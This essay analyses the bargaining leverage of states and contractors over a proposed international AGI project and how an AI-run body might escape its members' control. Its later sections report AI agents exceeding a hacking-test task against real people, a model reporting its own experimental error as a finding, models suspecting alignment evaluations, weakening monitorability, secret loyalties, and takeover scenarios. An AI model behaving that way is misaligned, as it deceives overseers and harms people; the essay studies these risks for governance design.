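The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which takes Intelsat as its model. Forethought published it as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong. Nine founding members would fund and oversee the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chip production depends on their companies. Taiwan could buy shares later but would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

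The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that stop training frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to governments and companies, but companies would get no votes. The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one. These decisions include which company develops the AGI, what limits to put on its goals and when to deploy it.

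The founders' consent matters more than the share of the votes. If no one but the founders had bought shares when the project began, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and could reach a two-thirds majority alone. Its only constraint would be the requirement that five other founders agree. Forethought's draft treaty, an appendix to the plan, leaves that requirement out.

The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would forbid any run above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought would preserve the other founders' leverage by giving all founders access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also divide the encrypted model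 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among them, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights.

In the introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought proposes that the United States run the project day to day and that other countries have influence over only a few decisions. It thinks the United States would be more likely to accept this arrangement, and that the project would be less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

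### What the other founders could threaten

The United States might join willingly, to share the cost and secure its supply of chips. Forethought suggests that if it preferred to go alone, other countries could threaten to withhold chips, lithography machines or other equipment, or to supply China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI. They could build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", or buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in a joint project. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

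Forethought accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would take greater risks if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first. It also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. However, such a small concession would also give the other founders little control.

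The threat to withhold chip equipment is the most serious. Chatham House, a London think tank, advises middle powers to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, and gives the Dutch company ASML as an example. However, ASML's best machines contain American parts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also points out that America's East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, so a threat to supply China instead is hard to believe. In a newsletter on middle powers, Forethought concedes that this threat works only if China is a credible alternative.

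A rival project would be expensive but affordable. Reed reports an estimate by Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, that frontier models would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than Google's parent company planned to invest in 2026. Supply is the harder problem. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, countries that build their own computing capacity come to depend on others for hardware and maintenance. Like EFAI, the rival would probably need American chips, which the US government could withhold.

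Most of these threats are more useful before the treaty is signed than after, because a founder that has signed has promised its support and would have to break the treaty to carry out the threats.

### Two designs in which states would also depend on the body

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulation met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not certified.

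The agency would own no chips, so its power over importers would depend on the few states that make chips and chip equipment, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the United States supplied an uncertified ally in the Gulf, the agency could object but could not stop the shipment. It would also have little power over the United States, which does not have to import chips that its own companies design and sell. The certificate would give the exporters leverage over everyone else, and the agency would decide when they should use it.

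This leverage would last beyond one sale. Belfield argues that advanced chips are "hard to stockpile" because new generations soon make them obsolete. Supplying chip-making equipment is riskier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends stricter limits on equipment than on chips, because a country could join an agreement, build chip factories and then leave with years of production ahead of it.

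A more ambitious proposal would put most of the world's frontier compute in a few facilities under one international organization. States would use the organization's models there, under supervision. If a state broke the rules, the organization could cut it off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing time. It could therefore interrupt a state's current work, whereas Belfield's agency could deny a state its next chips.

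The organization would still need chips, electricity and land for its facilities. The proposal would keep it under control by letting a minority of members, perhaps 30%, switch off its computers remotely. The facilities would also be far from cities, so that a state could destroy one as a last resort without killing many people. Only states with suitable weapons could do that, so a military power would have a form of control that a small member with the same vote lacked.

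Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States would make the decisions and consult its allies, who could withdraw if they objected. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which each partner country's level of access depends partly on what it contributes. That programme's history suggests that a partner can be useful and still replaceable. Turkish companies were making more than 900 parts for the aircraft when the United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. The United States kept buying Turkish parts while it found other suppliers.

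### Supplies delivered once and supplies needed continuously

A founder's leverage depends on whether the project will need more of what the founder supplies. A founder provides founding capital, installed chips and know-how once, and cannot easily take them back. But the project has a continuing need for electricity, replacement chips, military protection and legal permission to operate, which a founder can stop providing after it loses a vote.

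Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb afterwards. Britain and Canada could stop sending scientists, but they could not take back the knowledge the Americans had already gained.

Legal permission includes a promise by member governments to ban large training runs outside the project. These bans would be the only reason the project had no competitors in member countries, so a founding state with many chips could threaten to lift its ban. This threat would be serious from the United States, where the leading AI companies are, but much weaker from New Zealand.

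A continuing supply also loses its value as leverage if the project can build up stocks or find another supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a supplier's power depends not only on its market share but also on how much stock its customers hold, what switching would cost them, and how long they would need to approve another supplier or build new capacity. A second chip designer helps the customer little if both designers use the same factory.

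Founders can turn some one-off supplies into continuing ones. A founder that promises $20 billion and pays $4 billion a year for five years keeps some leverage until the last payment, whereas paying it all on the first day would leave it nothing to withhold. Belfield describes a technical way to do this with chips, which would slow down or stop unless an outside party kept renewing their certificates.

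### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign companies lose bargaining power after they invest. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain the sequence in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company can choose among several countries, so a government offers it good terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move the mine elsewhere, and local firms may learn to do the same work. The government can then raise taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain because the original terms stop reflecting what each side needs from the other.

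Founders that mainly supply money are most like the mining company. Australia and New Zealand would probably be in this position, as would Britain once its researchers had passed on what they knew. Like the government with the mine, the project could keep what these states had paid for and have less reason to listen to them.

Vernon's account fits the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany less well as long as the project keeps needing better chips. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Host governments did not gain power over them as predictably as they had over mines and oil wells. Where technology kept changing and companies were part of global production networks, bargains became obsolete very slowly, and the companies' power could even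 grow. Kobrin judged bargaining success by the parent company's ownership share in the subsidiary, a rough measure. Still, the explanation fits ASML because its customers will want its next machine as well as the one they have.

The United States would gain from the same process as a host, because the project would sink half of its data-centre investment on American land, under American law. The other founders would host the other half and could gain leverage in the same way. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that foreign governments could, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promises. Canada, which has cheap electricity, might therefore gain more lasting leverage by hosting a large data centre than by contributing the same value in cash.

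### From founding to five years after AGI

Suppose the founders sign the treaty in year 0, the first large training run takes place in year 2, and the project builds AGI in year 5. The table shows how many months of serious disruption each withdrawal would cause. Each figure is the replacement time minus the time until serious damage (R − H), or zero if the replacement comes in time.

The numbers are invented, except for the data centre building times. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take twelve.

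| What stops | Founding (year 0) | First large run (year 2) | AGI (year 5) | Five years later (year 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One founder's payments | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers from one founder | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Electricity for a data centre with a quarter of the compute | 0 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| New advanced chips | 60 | 24 | 24 | 24, or 0 if the project has another source |
| The contractor's staff | 3 | 9 | 18 | 6 |

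In year 2 the project has enough cash for six months but needs nine months to find another investor, so losing one founder's payments disrupts it for three months. By year 5 it can sell AI services and no longer needs the founder's payments. Its chips would last three years, but a new source would take five years to develop, leaving a two-year gap. At the founding it has no chips, so it would have to wait the full five years.

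The host's leverage grows once the project has built its data centre there. In year 0 the project can still choose another country. After it has built, it would lose a quarter of its compute for a year if the host cut the power. By year 10 the project can build faster, but the host still has some leverage.

The pattern depends on how soon AGI arrives and how much the project earns. If AGI took fifteen years, the project would need several more rounds of capital, and founders could attach conditions to each round. Even a profitable project might ask for money to grow faster than its earnings allowed, as the World Bank does.

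Forethought's treaty is meant to be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In this example the deadline falls in year 10, when founders that supplied only money or researchers would have nothing left to withhold. Intelsat's members also postponed their permanent agreement, but they expected the American technical lead to shrink in the meantime. AGI could instead widen the lead of whoever controlled the project.

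### The company that builds the system

The contractor's leverage would also grow. At the start of the project, the board could choose among several developers. Once it was under way, members would ban unapproved frontier training elsewhere, so companies without the contract would gradually lose their skill at it. The board would own the models, but the contractor's engineers would know why a training run had failed, which safety tests were unreliable and how to fix both.

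In the example, dismissing the contractor in year 5 would cause 18 months of disruption. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI models at around seven months. If China had not joined and the gap was still about that size, the project could not change contractors without losing its lead. The contractor would know this when the board asked it to delay a release or spend more on safety.

Bostrom describes how the US government controls its defence contractors by being, usually, their main customer and by placing its own staff in their factories to check quality and progress. An AGI project could do the same if it could hire enough people who understood the work. But Bostrom warns that AI development may move too fast for ordinary regulation, and that much would then depend on the judgement of the people in charge. A board that met once a month might learn about an important decision after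 the contractor had made it.

A recent dispute shows that an AI company may refuse what a powerful customer wants. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August 2026. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

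The Pentagon could blacklist one developer because it could buy from others, but an AGI project with a single contractor would have no other supplier to turn to. The dispute also shows that the contractor's home government could pressure it directly, outside the project's voting rules. If the contractor were American, the other founders might not know whether it was following the board's instructions or Washington's.

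Hiring two companies would reduce the danger if each could take over the other's work, but it would also mean sharing secrets more widely and might mean dividing the compute between two teams. The board could use the project's own AI to check the contractor, but because the contractor would have trained that AI, the board would need an independent way to test it.

### Writing safeguards before the leverage is gone

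Founders can foresee most of these problems, so they could refuse to join unless the treaty spread out their payments, put data centres on their territory and required a second contractor. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) concludes that a binding commitment is most likely to work if the weaker side secures it while it still has leverage. The paper models bargaining between humans and AI, not between states, but it supports the smaller founders securing these terms before they hand over their money and researchers.

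Foreign investors have protected themselves in similar ways. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, two American companies fared very differently, with Kennecott receiving nearly full compensation and Anaconda none. Eden and colleagues attribute the difference to Kennecott's alliances inside and outside Chile. Bostrom follows the example of such companies when he recommends that an AGI developer spread its assets across countries and attract influential investors who would lose money if a government seized it.

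A safeguard works only if members are able and willing to use it. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on the atomic bomb after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets. Britain could not enforce the agreement, and it needed American loans and military support.

The rule that two-thirds of the founders must consent would face the same difficulty. Suppose the United States wants to deploy a system early, and each of the other eight founders independently has an even chance of refusing. The chance that at least four refuse, and so block the decision, is 64%. If fear of losing American protection or access to AI reduces each founder's chance of refusing to one in four, the chance of a block falls to 11% under the same treaty and allocation of votes.

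Members also need to know when to object. A government without its own AI experts might not recognize a dangerous training run, or might believe a false assurance that it was safe. Even with good information, it might hesitate to shut down a data centre that its hospitals and banks relied on.

Britain regained nuclear cooperation with the United States in 1958, after it had built and tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. By then it had knowledge to exchange and could manage without American help. Members of an AGI project would find it harder to follow that example, because they would have agreed not to train frontier models of their own. They could still keep teams that knew how to test and run such models, but the project would have to let those teams work on its newest systems, or their skills would soon be out of date.

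## A body whose AI could replace staff, revenue and suppliers

In the invented example of an AGI project, a chip supplier could still disrupt the work ten years after the project's founding. Some researchers think a project with capable enough AI might eventually need no outside suppliers.

### From AGI project to world government

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. They describe the note as work in progress. Their argument has four premises:

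1. Alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AI system pursue the goals they choose.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over those goals, including later changes to them.
3. AGI sets off a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, which speeds it up again. The project soon has superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.
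4. Nobody stops the project before its lead becomes overwhelming.

Such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative. They think a takeover becomes more likely the faster AI improves, the longer it keeps improving, and the less the project relies on third parties.

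There is some evidence for the third premise. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at one leading developer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably explained most of the change. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic still used chips made by other companies, so faster research did not make it independent of suppliers.

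MacAskill and Hadshar think a project run by several governments would be harder to stop by threatening war or a chip embargo, because it could include the whole chip supply chain. But the suppliers would then be members, and could still refuse to deliver.

The second premise also limits what the argument shows about member states. If they appoint the board and the board controls the AI, the project may become independent of the rest of the world while its members, acting together, still govern it. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a multilateral project partly for this reason. They suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to agree, the chance would be 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders decide independently, which is doubtful if three of them rely on the fourth for military protection.

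For the body to escape its own members, its managers would have to stop needing the people through whom members restrain them.

### Managers who no longer need people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument about national rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order. AI could remove that restraint if it surpassed top human experts in areas such as weapons development and public administration, could control robots that did physical work, and obeyed one leader. Governments and armies would also have to use it. The report acknowledges that this would require AI far more capable than that of 2025.

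It also estimates that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

An international body's director could use a much smaller AI workforce to escape supervision. An inspector who disagrees with the director can now resign, warn a government or talk to a journalist. If AI did most of the work, member states would lose these informants, as well as the leverage they gain from lending experts. The board might then know little except what the director's AI reported.

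Applying this to an international body is an inference, and the two cases differ in an important way. A president who replaces soldiers with machines already has a territory and an army, which a director general lacks. An organization could replace all its staff with AI and still be unable to stop the host state's police from switching off the machines.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country now takes the cooperation of many people. AI could make it much easier to turn money into labour, because its owner could make more copies, though Hadshar acknowledged that a shortage of compute might slow this down. A manager who replaced people with AI would therefore depend on fewer suppliers. Those suppliers could find it easier to act together, since a chip maker can stop deliveries with one decision while ten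 thousand employees have to organize a strike.

### What AI would have to replace

Apart from the test results and other claims with a named source, the following comparison of resources is inferred from the older organizations.

To replace expert labour, AI would have to do the staff's work without needing experts to correct it. It is already very good at long tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. The best public models succeed about half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years (6.2 doublings).

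Models do less well when the work needs judgement. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI inspectorate would need such evaluations whenever developers produced a new kind of system.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar weakness when it gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts. One of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment but set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which Astra reported as a finding about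 the models' abilities. An inspectorate that made the same mistake could declare a dangerous model harmless.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. An international body using such models could therefore already manage with fewer experts on loan, but it would still need its own. As AI replaced its staff, leverage would shift to the company that supplied the AI and to the few people who could tell when the AI was wrong.

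AI can replace analysis more easily than information, because it cannot inspect a site that a government keeps closed. A body that sold AI services would gain one new source of information from its customers' requests. A sudden rise in questions about designing chips for a secret data centre, for example, might be a useful warning. But governments that feared surveillance could forbid their officials and companies to use the service, so the body could lose customers by monitoring their requests.

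Revenue could replace members' contributions if customers paid more for the body's AI than it cost to build and run. The body would then depend on those customers and on the governments that let it sell to them. Suppose it has annual sales of $20 billion, 30% of them in one country, and costs of $16 billion, mostly for data centres that it must pay for whether or not anyone uses them. If that country bans the service and costs do not fall, a $4 billion surplus becomes a $2 billion loss. The country would have this leverage even if it had never joined the body. The body could try to sell the unused capacity elsewhere, though probably at a lower price, especially if companies offered models that were nearly as good.

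To replace its physical suppliers, the body would need AI that could run chip factories and power stations, and robots that could build and repair them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that matching people at every task would require significant technological progress. The first robots would contain chips, so the body would depend on existing chip makers while it built their replacement. Its factories would also need land, which would give host governments more leverage.

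AI can reduce the need for chips much sooner by finding ways to do the same work with less computing. This would help an inspectorate more than a body that wanted the world's best model, because rivals could use the same savings.

If the body had its own police or army, it would not need governments to enforce its decisions or protect its data centres. AI could help design weapons and plan operations, but the body would still have to make or buy the weapons. A host government would probably notice a weapons factory and close it. Hacking another country's weapons would require no factory, but the country might treat it as an act of war. Until the body could defend itself, it would depend on its host and its best-armed members.

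AI could not produce legal recognition, because that depends on what governments and courts are willing to accept. Recognition gives an organization the right to own property and sign contracts, and usually protects it from lawsuits. If a host state withdrew recognition, creditors might be able to seize the body's data centres through local courts. AI could write a good legal argument for recognition, and governments that relied on the body would have reason to accept it. Most states could refuse recognition without doing the body much harm, but it could not so easily ignore a refusal by a host state or a large market. A body with overwhelming military force might be able to do without recognition, so the strongest argument for complete independence depends more on coercion than on revenue.

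### The comparison with oil states

Oil states offer evidence about what happens when rulers need less money from the people they govern. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reviews the theory that a government with oil income can reduce taxes and spend more on public services and political supporters. Citizens who pay little tax may then demand less say over how it governs. Scholars of the Middle East summarized this as "no representation without taxation". In an AI body, dues-paying members would correspond to the taxpayers, and income from AI services to the oil money.

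A field experiment in Indonesia tested taxes and windfalls separately. The tax treatment led people to monitor public officials more, but the windfall treatment did not. Ross also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which concluded that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Oil usually keeps existing authoritarian governments in power, and it is much less clear that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

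Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also affect democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had not properly accounted for this. They used data going back to 1800, compared each country with its own past, and found no general resource curse.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) then used the same data to show that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. The difference was fivefold when only countries with larger oil incomes counted as producers.

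They attribute the change to who received the profits. Until the 1960s a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s governments nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers directly. An AI body would likewise gain little independence from high sales if its chip supplier or contractor took most of the profit.

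Other scholars doubt that oil has the same effect everywhere. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They find no evidence for it once they correct for the unusual survival of the small oil states there. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

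The shah of Iran fell in 1979 despite huge oil revenues. One explanation is that he had no alliance with any independent social class. Income can free rulers from depending on taxpayers without giving them supporters who will defend them in a crisis. An AI body that stopped consulting its members because it no longer needed their money might get no help from them if a host state seized its data centres.

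Oil states still depend on outsiders. They need buyers, so American sanctions were able to cut Iran's oil exports by more than half in 2018 and 2019. Many hire foreign companies for difficult drilling, and some need military protection. Kuwait was rich when Iraq invaded in 1990, but it needed a coalition led by the United States to drive the Iraqi army out. An AI body would be more vulnerable than most oil states because it would have no territory and its product would lose value quickly without new chips.

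Customers can also protect a seller they need. Ross mentions the theory that oil helps undemocratic leaders obtain foreign support against their challengers. Countries that relied on an AI body might similarly defend it against a member that wanted to shut it down. Like an oil state, the body would depend less on those meant to control it and more on its customers.

### When every input is necessary

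If an AI body replaced its members' money and experts but still had to buy chips, it might seem to have won most of its independence. Such a tally is misleading if the body needs all three inputs at once. Economists call inputs perfect complements when extra amounts of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Let m, s and c be the shares of the money, staff and chips it needs that the body actually has. The share of its work that it can do is then

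Q = min(m, s, c)

where "min" means the smallest of the three. With all the money and staff it needs but only half the chips, the body can do half its work.

Suppose the largest member initially provides 60% of the body's money, members lend 50% of its staff, and one government controls 80% of the chip supply. AI then lets the body earn most of its income and do most of the borrowed experts' work. The table shows how much work the body could still do after each withdrawal, once it had spent its reserves and its installed chips had worn out.

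| What stops | Before AI replaces money and staff | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The largest member's money | 40% | 95% |
| Experts on loan | 50% | 90% |
| Chips that one government controls | 20% | 20% |

The average loss falls from 63% to 32%, so an index that gave each input equal weight would show that dependence had halved. But the government that controls the chips can still stop 80% of the work. In a real organization, the government's leverage might grow, because AI would be doing tasks that people used to do without it.

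That government's companies could also take much of the money that the body saved. If replacing staff with AI saved $3 billion a year, a chip maker without competitors could charge the body almost that much more each year before keeping the staff became the better option. Oil-producing governments were in the same position before the 1970s, when they had a valuable resource but received little of the profit from it.

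In practice, inputs are rarely perfect complements. The body could train smaller models when chips ran short, or rehire people for some of its work. Its own income would also help it stockpile chips, although an export ban could still stop later deliveries.

### Free from members' money, from one state or from everyone

A body is financially independent if it can pay for its work without its members' contributions. This is the easiest kind of independence to achieve, and the World Bank's main lending arm already covers its running costs without such contributions. An AI body could do the same without building AGI, provided its services made a profit and its members let it keep enough of that profit.

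A body is independent of any single state if no government can stop its work alone. Dues from many small contributors can provide the financial part of that independence. A body that earned all its own money could still be stopped by one government if its only data centre were in that country.

This kind of independence requires spare capacity in everything the body needs. It could build data centres in five countries, each with a quarter of the compute it needs, so that any four could do all its work. It would then pay for 25% more compute than it used. It could also spread its sales and bank accounts across countries, but it has no comparable way to spread its supply of the most advanced chips. Suppliers in many countries may also all obey the same government, as the International Criminal Court's experience with sanctions suggests.

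To be independent of all outside parties, the body would have to produce or seize everything it needs and defend itself against governments that wanted to regain control of it. Such independence follows only from the world-government argument, and only if all four of its premises hold. The body would also have to survive until it could defend itself, while its suppliers and host governments could still stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that governments outside the project might steal its models or attack it to prevent such an outcome. As the body came closer to complete independence, other states would have more reason to act while they still could.

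### Who checks the body's AI

A body that replaced its staff with AI would become the principal of an agent it might not fully understand. It would need to screen the system before use, monitor its work and be able to replace it.

Screening would mean testing the system, and tests are unreliable if the system behaves better when it suspects one. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI also says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

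Monitoring often means using one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A secretariat could therefore have a complete record of its AI's work and still not know why the AI made a decision.

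AISI has had this problem with AI agents it was running itself. In August 2026 it reported that agents in a test of hacking ability had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. In principal–agent terms this was slack, whether or not the agents had goals of their own. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing how it designed its tests. By October it could resume most of its work.

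An AI inspectorate would resemble AISI. AISI's specialist staff did not prevent the incident, but it could investigate and correct the failure because it still had them. A body that had dismissed its experts to save money would have to ask the system's developer for help.

The developer might not tell the AI body everything. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. This is an ordinary commercial reason, but the redactions prevented outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning. An AI body could demand full access in its contract, but it might still not be allowed to tell its members what it learned.

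Like the contractor on an AGI project, the developer would keep some leverage after delivering the system, because the body would need its help with updates and repairs. If the body switched the system off, it would need a replacement or enough staff to take over the work. Keeping some of its own experts would therefore protect the body against the developer as well as against the AI's mistakes.

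Worse, a dishonest developer could supply AI with what Forethought describes as a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its owner but pursues someone else's aims. Such a system could pass the loyalty on to a successor it helped build. Auditors might miss this if they had weaker AI than the developer or too little access to the model and its training data. The AI systems of 2025 could be trained to deceive users only in simple, easily detected ways, so this danger depends on future advances. But a secret loyalty would give a company, or a government that controlled the company, a way to direct an international body without a vote or a financial contribution.

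Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and an international body could do the same for its own work. It could then use one developer's system to check another's, ideally with the two developers in different countries.
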